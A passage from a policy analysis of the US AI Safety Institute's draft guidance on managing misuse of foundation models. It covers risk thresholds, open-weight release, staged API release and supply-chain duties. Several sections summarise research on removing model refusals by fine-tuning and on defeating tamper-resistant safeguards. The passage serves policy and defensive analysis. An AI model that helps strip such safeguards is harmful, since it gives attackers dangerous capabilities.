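|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | Define a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match mitigations to expected capabilities | Partly matches Schuett and colleagues |
| Theft or unauthorized access (3.2) | Adjust or halt development until the risk is within thresholds | Adjust or halt development until the risk is "adequately managed" | Narrower than MIRI's red lines |
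| Release decision (5.3) | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay | Eases SIIA's concern, though SIIA did not request it |
| Last resort in Appendix B | "not develop the model at all" | Delay development | Moves away from MIRI |
| Withdrawing a released model (Appendix B) | If misuse risk is "significant" | If misuse risk is "sufficiently extreme" | Moves away from MIRI |

The new Practice 2.1 includes both parts of a capability threshold, abilities and mitigations, but doesn't require the developer to say how strong an ability must be before the mitigations become necessary. The Institute came closest to this in Appendix E, where it suggested working out what level of performance an attacker would need from a model. The Institute also left out the other half of Schuett and colleagues' proposal, that a developer should not release a model with a dangerous ability until the mitigations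 are in place.

The guidance still leaves risk tolerance to the organization. Recommendation 2.1.2 has developers consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances", and the documentation for Practice 5.3 includes the basis for deciding that a release was within them. But no practice now tells the developer to set a tolerance. Schuett and colleagues had complained that the Institute used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably without defining either. The Institute resolved the inconsistency by dropping "risk threshold", but the glossary still doesn't define "risk tolerance".

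The margin of safety also changed. It was the gap between the estimated risk and the developer's limit ($50 million in the ransomware example), and is now the gap between the estimated risk and the "anticipated real-world risk". A company that estimates $150 million would sensibly allow for the possibility that the real figure is $200 million, but it would have no limit to compare either figure with.

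Deleting "canceled" probably matters less than changing the title of Practice 5.3. A company that delays a release until the risk is acceptable may end up delaying it forever, even if the guidance doesn't mention canceling. NIST changed the title from "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" to "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments." Under the old title, a developer was not supposed to release a model if it could not manage the risk. Now it should "determine whether" to modify or delay the release, and it could decide to do neither.

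The clearest instruction to halt is now recommendation 3.2.5, which applies only to models that depend on confidentiality for their safety. Appendix B still has a row headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the strongest action in that row is a delay. MIRI had asked for a full shutdown protocol, but the Institute removed access restrictions from the examples of planned responses to misuse in recommendation 6.2.2, though they remain an option in Appendix B.

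Most of these changes are in the direction SIIA wanted, but it had not asked for this wording; it had asked the Institute to acknowledge the limits of measurement. Schuett and colleagues kept the word "canceled" in their suggested text for Practice 5.3. NIST said in the Federal Register that the second draft included changes based on the first round of comments, but the five changes listed in its announcement did not include the removal of thresholds. The Institute may have been responding to SIIA, to the doubts about risk estimates that all three commenters shared, or to something else.

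The second draft doesn't include MIRI's main requests, which were numerical limits, red lines and a role for third parties in approving a developer's risk tolerance. It also doesn't mention safety cases or safety frameworks by name, although recommendation 2.1.3, to "articulate evidence" that planned mitigations are adequate, is a small step towards a safety case. The list of documentation now includes the criteria for choosing mitigations but no longer includes the level of risk that the developer considers unacceptable, so outsiders lose that information.

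In Recommendation 7.1.7, the Institute partly made up for these omissions by suggesting that developers consider aligning their transparency reports with public safety commitments, including those made in Seoul. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. This is a stricter stopping rule than any in the guidance itself.

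### Limits in developers' own frameworks

The safety frameworks that leading companies published in 2025 resemble Schuett and colleagues' proposal more than they resemble either of the Institute's drafts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two capability thresholds for each kind of danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. MIRI wanted a limit that specified both the size of the harm and its maximum probability, and OpenAI specifies only the size.

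Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The company does the review itself, as Schuett and colleagues had suggested. In February 2025 Meta went further than the Institute by saying it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if Meta could not reduce the risk.

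The companies that set these limits can also loosen them. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. It argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Requiring third-party approval, as MIRI proposed, would make such changes harder, but Anthropic's argument would still apply unless its competitors had to respect the same limits.

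## What the guidance asked of open-weight developers

A developer can enforce a limit after release only if it still controls the model. If people misuse a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can suspend their accounts, add filters or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to copies other people have downloaded. Anyone with suitable computers can run those copies in private, retrain them and pass them on.

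Retraining is a particular problem because it can remove safeguards cheaply. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a short, late stage of training. Someone who has the weights can undo much of this by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). Schuett and colleagues cited three papers on this. In one, researchers removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 each. In another, researchers retrained GPT-4, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Closed models therefore share the weakness, but OpenAI could change or close its service, while Meta could not take back Llama 2 after releasing the weights.

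### Practices that assume control of the model

Several parts of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

| First draft | What a developer can do after publishing the weights | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective 3, preventing theft | Protect its unpublished models | Keep the published weights from anyone |
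| Practice 5.1, assessing a planned release | Apply what it learns to its next model | Reverse the release |
| Practice 6.1, monitoring | Collect reports from users, researchers and hosting platforms | See what people ask a model that runs on their own computers |
| Practice 6.2, responding to misuse | Publish a safer version, warn likely targets, ask platforms to remove harmful variants | Restrict or switch off copies that people already have |
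| Appendix B, example safeguards | Rely on safeguards from training, until someone trains them away | Filter requests, suspend users or withdraw the model |

The Institute had partly allowed for this. Objective 3 is to prevent theft only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk". The title of Practice 6.1 begins "Where possible", and recommendation 6.1.6 is that developers consider other ways of detecting malicious behavior when attackers can run the model themselves. Under 6.2.3, a developer that can't reduce access should plan how cases of misuse will affect its later decisions. An open-weight developer could therefore follow Objectives 3 and 6 without attempting anything impossible. Appendix B makes fewer allowances, so critics had a stronger case there.

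Objective 3, which covers model theft, also matters to developers of open models before they publish. A company may plan to release a model's weights, then decide against it because final tests reveal a dangerous ability. If someone has already stolen the weights, withholding them won't stop the thief from using the model.

The theft calculation in Practice 3.2 can also be useful to these developers. In the earlier ransomware example, a company would accept at most $200 million a year in added losses and expected its planned model to add $300 million if criminals obtained the weights. The company could go ahead if it put the chance of theft below two thirds. A developer that plans to publish the weights should assume that criminals will get them, so it can see before paying to train the same model that the expected loss would be the full $300 million, which exceeds the limit.

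### The case that the draft was unfair to open models

The AI Alliance argued that parts of Objectives 5 and 6 "disproportionately impact open models". It objected to the idea that developers should be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use or moderate its behavior after release. It argued that much of an open model's value comes from the absence of central control, and that a developer that tried to keep control would have to involve itself in the operations of independent businesses. SIIA thought Objective 5 might be impossible for developers of open models to meet.

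Jung (2024), a think tank lawyer writing for TechFreedom, called Practices 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 "flatly hostile to open-source models" in the comment *In the Matter of Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Jung also thought it unclear whether or how developers of open models could comply with the practices on theft. In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024) objected that Objective 3 made publishing the weights look like a failure. Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models.

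Ball also considered nine of the 14 example safeguards in Appendix B fully incompatible with open release and thought one seemed to advise against it. The other four apply before release, so any developer can use them.

This count is a little harsh. One of the 14 safeguards is to give a model to a limited audience and expand access gradually, which a developer can do before publishing the weights. Another is to limit which employees can access the weights, which also makes sense until publication. A third is to add software that detects harmful requests. Meta publishes such software, called Llama Guard, for companies that build on its open models. Attackers can leave it out, but it helps an honest company whose customers may try to misuse its product. Ball's main point still holds, since most of the safeguards are of little use against someone who has a private copy of the model.

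The critics also thought the Institute had neglected the benefits of open models. The AI Alliance wrote that more people can use these models, adapt them to local needs and run them on their own equipment. It expected this to prevent a few companies from dominating the market and to reduce the risk of everyone depending on the same few models. SIIA mentioned benefits for public safety, competition, research and government. Jung cited NTIA's point that people can use an open model without sharing their data with another company. The same privacy makes misuse hard to monitor, because the developer can't see an attacker's data either.

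ITIF's Center for Data Innovation asked for guidance that recognized the "unique challenges and opportunities" of both open and closed models.

The Alliance argues that open models improve safety because outsiders can examine them and find weaknesses that a closed model might hide. In ordinary software, this scrutiny protects people because they want to install the fix. It is less effective against misuse, because if researchers discover a way to make a model help with a weapon, the developer can fix the next version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it. The argument is stronger for research into how models work, since the results can also improve closed models. Ball noted that on the day NIST released the draft, it also released a testing tool that works only on open models.

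Ball also argued that powerful open models had been available for as long as the Institute had existed, and that nobody could point to a major security incident that would not have happened without them. This was reassuring evidence about the models of 2024, but it was weaker than it sounds because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran in private. A good record for one generation of models is also little evidence about the safety of a much more capable one.

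Jung overstated the problem in writing that the draft mentions weighing benefits only in a note on its last page, since recommendation 2.1.3 mentions it too. But that note, endnote 48, is the only passage about the benefits of access to weights in particular, such as innovation and safety research, and a developer deciding whether to publish weights could easily miss it.

The critics disagreed about the remedy. Jung wanted NIST to write one document for open models and another for closed ones, or at least to mark which practices applied to which. The AI Alliance preferred recommendations that did not single out any type of model and that gave each task to whoever could do it best. Separate documents would be clearer for developers, but they would also give legislators a ready-made list of rules for open models alone, which the Alliance would presumably not have welcomed.

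### The case for keeping a release reversible

Because tests can miss a dangerous ability, MIRI suggested adding to Practice 5.1 that developers of powerful models might need to "only deploy in a way that is reversible". These developers would let customers send requests through an API to a model on the developer's own servers, and would not publish the weights.

Being able to withdraw a model can greatly reduce the expected harm from releasing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that testing has missed a danger that would cause $100 million of harm a month. If the developer offers the model through an API and takes two months to notice the danger and withdraw the model, the expected harm is 5% × $200 million = $10 million. If it publishes the weights and attackers use them for two years, the expected harm is 5% × $2.4 billion = $120 million.

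But the benefits of publishing also last. If open weights were worth an extra $5 million a month to society, they would bring $120 million over the two years. The extra expected harm is $110 million, so publishing would be slightly better. If the chance of a missed danger were 10%, the extra harm would be $220 million and the API would be clearly better. MIRI's advice is therefore strongest for models whose abilities are most uncertain, and MIRI did limit it to powerful models.

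Schuett and colleagues took a position between MIRI's and the Alliance's. They thought open models had significant benefits, including new research, outside oversight and less concentrated control, and they described the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps as unhelpful. But they also thought open models might increase misuse, because people can remove the safeguards, nobody can reverse the release, and the developer can't exclude particular users such as terrorists. They wanted NIST to modify some practices for open models, perhaps in an appendix. Under their proposal, developers would consider alternatives to publishing the weights, assess risks more extensively before opening a highly capable model, and not open a model that was "more capable than all existing models".

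This last rule is clear and would have stopped few releases, because the most capable model has usually been closed, but it is a poor guide to danger. If the best closed model can help with an attack, its developer can at least watch for people who try. A slightly less capable open model would satisfy the rule, yet it could give attackers nearly the same help with nobody watching. Comparing the new model only with other open models would not work either, because no open model could then improve on the best one already published. The request for a fuller assessment is more useful because a developer can ask directly what an attacker would gain from having the weights.

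Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) made the fairly modest request that the guidance not discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk. The researchers were referring to elements of the guidance that suit some kinds of release better than others, such as API monitoring. On this reading, a developer's inability to monitor an open model would not by itself be a reason to keep it closed.

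MIRI would probably have counted that inability as a reason, at least for a powerful model. The Stanford request also depends on someone looking for the evidence, since a developer that barely tests its model will find little risk. The request would work better combined with the fuller assessment that Schuett and colleagues proposed.

### How the second draft changed each practice

The changes that NIST announced for open models vary considerably from one practice to another.

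The U.S. AI Safety Institute added "(if necessary)" to the title of Objective 3 and replaced "model theft" with "unauthorized access". A footnote distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use, such as violating a model's terms of service. Someone who downloads published weights has permission to do so, which addresses Ball's complaint that publishing them looked like a failure. Under Practice 3.1, developers now assess whether unauthorized access would pose or significantly increase misuse risk, which it usually would not once the weights are public.

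The burden on open-weight developers fell, mainly because the wording became clearer. The first draft had already limited the objective to cases where protection was necessary, and its glossary defined model theft as a kind of unauthorized access. The AI Alliance had wanted the emphasis on confidentiality to apply only to proprietary models. The Institute did not go that far, which was sensible because a developer may need to protect an open model until it is published.

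The second draft further reduced the burden on developers in its guidance on release decisions. The first draft's recommendation 5.1.2 includes a warning that sharing weights can significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. The corresponding recommendation in the second draft, 5.2.1, is only to consider how many people would have access and how much access they would have. The Institute also removed Appendix B's suggestion that developers "consider when it is appropriate" to make weights widely available. The appendix still includes the warning that a developer can't easily prevent people from sharing and modifying published weights.

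The Institute did not include Stanford's statement about open release in the sections on scope and objectives, although NIST expressed support for "both open and closed models" in its announcement. It also did not adopt MIRI's preference for reversible release as a general rule, or limit how capable an open model could be.

The new Appendix B also has no note on the benefits of access to weights. Recommendation 2.1.1 is to consider the costs and benefits of planned mitigations, though it does not mention open weights. If the mitigation is to keep a model closed, the costs include the research and competition that open weights would have made possible. The Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed what it called "more robust guidance" on weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

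The Institute shifted the monitoring burden more than it reduced it. It removed "Where possible" from the title of Practice 6.1 and dropped the recommendation about models that attackers run themselves. It now recommended that developers account for differences between deployment strategies and work with platforms, cloud companies, researchers and the police to track misuse. In Appendix B, it suggested that developers with "available weights" maintain a feedback mechanism for learning of misuse and work with hosting platforms to deal with model versions meant for misuse.

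The feedback mechanism matches the AI Alliance's request that developers collect reports of problematic outputs, run bug bounties and keep improving their models, though the first draft already included bounties in Practice 6.5. On this point, the AI Alliance's claim that NIST adopted many of its recommendations is fair. But a feedback channel is a weak replacement for monitoring because it depends on reports from honest users, researchers and victims, who may see no sign of a careful attacker's misuse.

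Feedback channels intrude less on privacy than monitoring does. In its second-round comment, which does not address open weights, the Center for Democracy & Technology opposed monitoring that gives developers indiscriminate access to people's conversations, and wanted them to use methods that show only anonymous, aggregate data. A developer that relies on voluntary reports of misuse avoids the privacy problem but loses the broad view of usage that these methods provide.

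The guidance on responding to misuse changed little for open models. Under Recommendation 6.2.3, the developer should still plan how misuse will inform later decisions, "especially when reducing access to the model may not be possible". The burden fell slightly because the examples in 6.2.2 no longer include access restrictions.

The list of safeguards in Appendix B grew from 14 examples to 20. By a count similar to Ball's, a developer that publishes its weights can use about 11 of them, compared with four in the first draft. Most of the safeguards incompatible with open weights remain, so the improvement comes mainly from additions. These include training a model to lose harmful knowledge (unlearning), working with security experts to repair weak infrastructure, and helping scientists improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Measures like the last two reduce the harm from every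 model, including copies that nobody controls.

The Institute also added a sentence to Section 2 saying that implementation "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer". This helps many open projects, although it applies equally to small companies with closed models. It partly matches a request from Schuett and colleagues, who wanted NIST's expectations to vary with a model's risks and benefits as well as with what its developer could afford. A small team's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and if the team publishes the weights, its lack of money doesn't limit the harm. When a small developer can't afford the necessary testing, it is better for someone else to help with it.

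### Starting behind an interface

In a new row of Appendix B headed "Release the model in stages," the Institute suggested that a developer consider offering a model through an API "to understand its impacts before making its weights available". A developer could also begin with a limited audience, such as security professionals. In Recommendation 5.3.2, the Institute likewise favored ways of deploying a model that provide real-world evidence without significant risk.

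Staged release is a compromise between MIRI's position and the Alliance's. MIRI would have the developer of a powerful model offer it only through an API, whereas in a staged release the API is a step toward publishing the weights. In an earlier submission to NTIA, SIIA listed staged release among the ways to reduce the risks of open models, and it repeated this in its comment to the Institute.

OpenAI used an older version of this idea in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse along the way. Appendix B suggests something similar, that developers learn from "weaker systems" as they deploy models one after another. The advantage of starting with an API is that the developer can observe the same model it intends to publish and can still withdraw it.

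The main weakness is that people can do less with an API than with the weights. A trial may reveal that users can trick the model into giving dangerous advice, but it is less likely to reveal what the model could do after an attacker had spent weeks retraining it. In the example above, suppose a two-month trial has an 80% chance of revealing a danger that testing missed. The expected harm is then 0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $120 million = $32 million, much less than the $120 million from immediate publication, and the trial delays the benefits of open weights by only two months. But three quarters of the remaining expected harm comes from dangers that the trial didn't reveal.

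The trial could also be a new burden for some developers. A company with a commercial service can add another model to it fairly easily. A university laboratory may have the money to train a model but not to serve it to thousands of people, and would need a partner to host it. On this point, the second draft is more demanding for such a developer than the first, which suggested gradual access but did not mention an API as the first step.

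### Testing and training before publication

A developer that plans to publish weights can also test what an attacker could do with the model by removing its refusals, training it further for a dangerous task and measuring the result. The AI Alliance's comment accepted part of this approach, saying NIST should recommend that developers of open models use red teams and appropriate fine-tuning before release.

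In recommendation 4.1.6 of the first draft, the Institute directly instructed developers to assess what an attacker could achieve "given access to the weights of a model" and other tools. The second draft spreads this idea over several recommendations. Developers should fine-tune a model or use other means to get its best performance (4.1.4), consider every level of access up to the parameters (4.2.7), and consider testing the model without safeguards (4.2.8). Together these recommendations describe a good test for an open model, but the Institute did not say that developers of open models especially need it.

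OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model generally did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and added only slightly to what other open models could already do in biology. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the models.

This is much better evidence than a test of the model's refusals, because OpenAI probably has more skill and equipment for retraining than most attackers. It is weaker evidence about future risk, since attackers can use methods that nobody had invented when OpenAI ran its tests. A model could also fall short of o3 and still be useful to an attacker, because o3 had outscored most of the expert virologists who took a test of laboratory troubleshooting. And OpenAI can't monitor people who run gpt-oss on their own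 computers, as it could with people who used o3.

Few other developers could run the test this well. A small developer that retrained its model badly would underestimate the danger, which would be a bigger mistake if it released the weights than if it offered the model through an API.

Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive retraining, which both drafts list among the examples in Appendix B. Ball wanted more specific advice about this and cited a 2024 method that trains a model to resist attempts to remove its safeguards. Later that year, other researchers found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat the method, so a developer should not rely on it for a serious danger.

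Filtering the training data looks more promising. If a model never learns dangerous information, an attacker has to teach it that information from the beginning instead of just removing a refusal. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained models on the rest. These models resisted extensive retraining much better than models with other safeguards, and they lost little or no ability in unrelated subjects. NIST had suggested data filtering in both drafts, before this evidence existed.

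The researchers also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could get around part of the protection. The models were smaller than the ones AI 800-1 covers, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Filtering probably works less well against cyberattacks, because attackers need mostly the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful to programmers.

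Developers have to filter training data before training, when they know least about what the model will be able to do. If they misjudge its capabilities, a company with a closed model can later add a filter to its service, but a developer of an open model has to correct the mistake before release. If dangerous material was left in the training data, the most reliable remedy may be to retrain the model.

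## What hosts, adapters, deployers and others should do

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its control over the model, but other companies gain some. A website that hosts the weights can take down a harmful version, and a company that builds an app on the model can see what its users ask for. The Institute's first draft gave these companies little advice.

In Section 2 of the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that downstream developers, deployers, auditors, civil society groups and government agencies have important roles, but said "they are not the focus of this document". It reasoned that initial developers have the most influence over a model's abilities, its safeguards and how people access it. It made one partial exception, for cloud companies that lead the deployment of a developer's model, because it thought this role gave them greater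 responsibilities.

Otherwise, the practices mention these parties mainly as contacts for the developer. Under recommendation 6.1.4, the developer should ask third-party distribution channels, such as a cloud company that offers the model through an API, to watch for misuse and report back. Under 7.1.4, the developer should tell downstream developers and deployers what steps to take.

### Applications built on someone else's model

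The AI Alliance thought this scope was too narrow. It described how a company builds an application from a language model that another company trained:

1. It defines the task and the main risks, such as inaccurate or slow answers.
2. It chooses a model, relying on tests that are typically the developer's job.
3. It collects the data it needs to adapt the model.
4. It adapts the model by writing prompts, connecting it to a set of documents or fine-tuning it.
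5. It improves the model's behavior with feedback from people or other AI systems.
6. It assesses the risks, adds safeguards and writes rules for use.
7. It deploys the application and monitors it, because the model may behave unexpectedly when it meets unfamiliar data.

The Alliance argued that each step can add risks but also offers a chance to reduce them. The risk also depends on the use. In the Alliance's example, the initial developer knows how well its model summarizes, but only the deployer knows whether it will summarize lunch menus or reports on terrorist threats.

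The Alliance therefore wanted NIST to advise on how to divide the work of evaluating risk among downstream developers, deployers and users. It worried that developers would otherwise have to "micromanage" other businesses. The Alliance suggested that if NIST did not want to cover everyone, it should limit the guidance to risks that developers are uniquely able to reduce.

This is a good argument about honest companies, but the example of an agency summarizing terrorist threats is more about mistakes than misuse, because the agency mainly has to worry that the summary will be wrong. A criminal gang that downloads a model can follow the same seven steps, except that it won't add safeguards at step 6. Downstream companies can stop misuse by their own customers, but not by an attacker who builds the application himself.

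SIIA also asked for guidance across the whole value chain and contrasted the draft with NIST's Generative AI Profile, which covers an AI system's entire life cycle. It pointed out that measuring misuse risk under Objective 4 depends heavily on who uses a model and how, which a developer can't determine alone. SIIA's members include companies at both ends of the chain, so moving duties downstream would relieve some of them and burden others.

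Stanford HAI preferred that the Institute develop similar guidance for the other actors, because it thought developers could help reduce every type of risk but were not always best placed to do so. It also wanted the guidelines to do more to fill gaps in knowledge about how people use foundation models. Those gaps make it harder to decide who should do what, because nobody can tell which company is best placed to stop a kind of misuse if no company has measured it.

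### What developers could do for downstream companies

Schuett and colleagues agreed with the Institute that the focus should stay on initial developers, but wanted more advice on how those developers should deal with everyone else. They noted that a downstream developer can increase misuse risk by making a model more capable or by removing its safeguards. They suggested that initial developers:

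- plan for misuse of downstream applications as well as of the model itself;
- extend protections for people who report problems to downstream developers;
- consider restricting how downstream developers can adjust the model;
- set up two-way channels for sharing information about risks and incidents.

They also suggested a sentence encouraging other companies to consider which practices might suit them, or an appendix that listed the relevant ones.

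CDT and Data & Society said downstream companies need more information from the developer. A test of the original model may measure something that matters little in the finished product. For example, a model's tendency to agree with its users might be a reasonable sign that it could manipulate them, but it is less relevant in an app that only sets reminders. Adaptation can also weaken safeguards by accident. The two groups cited research in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data eroded a model's safety training, and noted that some ways of prompting a model can weaken its safeguards without changing its weights.

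A company that doesn't know this may assume that its adapted model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original did. The two groups wanted developers to warn deployers how fragile the safeguards are and to give them tools for testing and repairing them, as Meta and Google had done for their open models. The AI Alliance likewise asked NIST to encourage user guides and safety tools. This would take developers little work compared with supervising their customers, and the companies that have the adapted models would do the testing.

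Compute providers rent out the computers that train and run models. Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers choose providers that check the identity of customers who order large training runs, protect model weights from theft, and keep records that investigators can use after an incident. They also warned of side-channel attacks, in which a spy learns secrets indirectly, such as from the timing of computations on shared equipment. Identity checks on large training runs would not catch a gang that rents a few chips to run a finished model, but the records might help the police trace it.

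### Defenses where attacks happen

Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy argued that many of the most effective defenses belong at the "attack surface", where an attacker uses what the model has produced. For disinformation this is typically a social media platform, and for software flaws it may be the code that runs critical infrastructure.

They wanted developers to identify the attack surface for each main threat and help its owners strengthen it. They suggested that model developers give software developers in critical fields early access to new models and share tools that detect watermarks. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a detector can find. A developer could let social media platforms use its detector to find automated accounts, even if it did not release the detector to the public.

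The Princeton researchers acknowledged that more sophisticated attackers could avoid the watermark by using open-weight models. Suppose 60% of posts from fake accounts have a watermark, and a platform's detector catches 90% of those. The platform will find 54% of the fake accounts' posts. If attackers then switch models until only 20% of the posts have a watermark, it will find 18%. Detecting suspicious behavior, such as hundreds of accounts posting at the same moment, doesn't depend on which model the attackers choose.

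The main advantage of defending the attack surface is that it does not depend on the model. Repairing a software flaw protects even against attackers who use no model, and it is the best defense against the gang that builds its own application.

The approach works less well when the target is hard to identify or protect. Someone can send a fake intimate image through a private message, where no platform is likely to see it, and the person it depicts can do little to prepare. Developers also can't make a platform or a utility company act on a warning, so the Princeton researchers seem right to have presented these defenses as a supplement to red-team testing.

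### The eight groups in the second draft

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute changed "not the focus" to "not the primary focus" and added a new Section 3, "Misuse risk management throughout the AI supply chain". The new section covers eight groups and refers most of them to specific objectives in the main guidance.

| Group | What the Institute says it can do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
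| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect model weights with physical security and cybersecurity; work with developers to keep this proportionate to the risk | 3 |
| Model hosting platforms, which distribute models and the datasets used to build them | Adopt terms of service that reduce misuse; monitor for evidence of misuse and report it | 6 and 7 |
| Downstream adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the initial developer's information, then manage the risks of their own version and use | All if necessary, especially 5 and 6 |
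| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service; add safeguards to models that people can use directly; monitor and report | 6 and 7 |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Test models; help set standards for audits; find ways to use evidence of real harm in risk assessments | 1, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Academics and external researchers | Develop new safeguards, ways to measure risk and ways to manage it | 1, 4 and 5 |
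| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings; enforce the law; share information; support outside evaluators; make society more resilient | None |
| Users and the public | Report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies; report flaws in models | None |

In discussing distribution platforms, the Institute also mentioned third-party platforms that host only a model's output, which would include social networks. These platforms can share information with others in the supply chain.

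NIST said it had added material for "a range of actors", and the list matches the wider scope the AI Alliance and SIIA requested. It also goes further than the sentence Schuett and colleagues proposed. But it takes up two pages, compared with sixteen for the seven objectives, and leaves out several of the commenters' more specific ideas.

The entry for compute providers includes protecting weights but not checking identities or keeping records. Recommendation 7.1.4, on telling downstream companies what to do, is unchanged from the first draft and does not mention how easily adaptation can weaken safeguards. CDT and Data & Society had also asked the Institute to add testing tools for deployers to the examples in Appendix B, but it did not.

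The Princeton argument had somewhat more success. A new row in Appendix B, "Collaborate across the supply chain to implement real-world protections", includes fixing weaknesses in infrastructure and working with others to filter out fraud. However, Section 3 has no entry for the organizations that own vulnerable software. Its entry for social networks mentions that they can share information, but not what they could do to make their own services harder to abuse, which is less than the Princeton researchers would have asked for.

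### One model from release to app store

An invented example shows how these entries would work together. A company trains Heron, a 70-billion-parameter model, and publishes the weights on a hosting platform along with a safety guide. A second company downloads Heron and fine-tunes it on thousands of ordinary marketing emails. The fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, but nobody notices, and the company uploads the new version to the same platform. A third company uses that version in an app that writes sales emails. The app runs on rented cloud servers, and customers get it from an app store.

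A gang subscribes to the app and uses it to write messages that appear to come from banks. A security researcher recognizes the app's style in several of the messages and reports it to the app store.

| Company | What it can see | What it could do | Most relevant advice in the second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | News reports and whatever others pass on | Publish a better version and warn other users | Practices 6.1 and 6.2 |
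| Hosting platform | Uploads and downloads | Remove the adapted version or attach a warning | Terms of service, monitoring and reporting |
| Adapter | Complaints from companies that use its version | Restore the refusals | Objectives 5 and 6 |
| App's developer | Customers' accounts and requests | Suspend the gang and add a filter | Objectives 5 and 6 |
| Cloud company | Who rents the servers | End the contract | Objective 3, on protecting weights |
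| App store | Reviews and complaints | Remove the app or require changes | Terms of service, monitoring and reporting |
| Email provider | The messages themselves | Block them | Share information |

The app's developer is in the best position to stop the gang. If it followed Objective 6, it would already scan requests for signs of fraud and have a plan for suspending accounts. It would know which customer sent the requests, and could act without affecting anyone else. Removing the app from the store would cut off every honest customer, and removing Heron's adapted version from the hosting platform would not remove copies that companies had already downloaded.

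But Section 3 does not make the app's developer responsible for acting first. The Institute wrote in the section's introduction that all these actors "should" manage misuse risk and collaborate, but in the eight entries that follow, it described only what each group "can" do. Its recommendations for initial developers are mostly direct instructions, such as "Monitor APIs" and "Establish clear organizational responsibilities". The difference has no legal force, but a busy company is more likely to act on an instruction than on a list of possibilities.

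The word "can" has some merit because these groups vary widely, and an adapter may be a single student with a laptop. Looser wording is also harder for legislators to turn into a list of duties, which SIIA had feared would happen to the guidance as a whole. A reasonable compromise would have been to keep "can" for most measures and use firmer wording for a few, such as passing on credible reports of misuse.

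The larger problem is that the Institute did not settle who is responsible when several companies could act. Suppose the adapter, the app's developer and the app store each have an independent 60% chance of catching the gang. Together they would catch it about 94% of the time. If each relies on the others and makes less effort, so that its own chance falls to 25%, together they would catch it only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than one company making its full effort alone.

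Reports of misuse also have to pass through several companies. Suspending the gang's account does not repair the weakened refusals, so the gang can move to another app built on the same version of Heron. To prevent this, the app store has to tell the app's developer, which has to tell the adapter. The adapter should also tell Heron's developer so that it can warn others. If each company passes on a report 70% of the time, 0.7³ ≈ 34% of reports will reach Heron's developer. A direct channel from the app store would raise this to 70%. This is a good reason for the two-way channels that Schuett and colleagues wanted, and for letting people report directly to the initial developer.

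The second draft recommends some of the necessary coordination. Under it, Heron's developer should ask distribution channels to monitor for misuse (6.1.4), work with adapters and cloud companies to track incidents (6.1.6) and share threat profiles across the supply chain (7.2.2). But these recommendations all rely on the initial developer to act first, and it may not know who its downstream users are. The adapter, for instance, never had to sign a contract or give its name.

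The initial developer's information can also become inaccurate when an adapter changes the model. The Institute suggested that adapters and application developers use this information "as a starting point". In this example, Heron's safety guide accurately describes a model that refuses to write fraudulent emails, but the app uses an adapted version that often complies. The app's developer would learn this only by testing that version or getting new test results from the adapter. The entry for these companies refers them to the rest of the guidance "if necessary", but doesn't tell adapters to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, which is probably the most useful thing an adapter could do.

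The gang can also download the adapted version and run it on its own computers. The app's developer and the app store are then no longer involved, and the hosting platform sees one more download among thousands. Only the email provider, the banks and the police can still stop the fraud, which is the situation the Princeton researchers had in mind.

### Reactions in the second round

The Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new section's "clear, actionable recommendations" for other actors. That description fits some entries better than others. A hosting platform can quickly act on "Adopt terms of service," but an application developer told to review all seven objectives if necessary still has to work out which of the objectives' practices apply.

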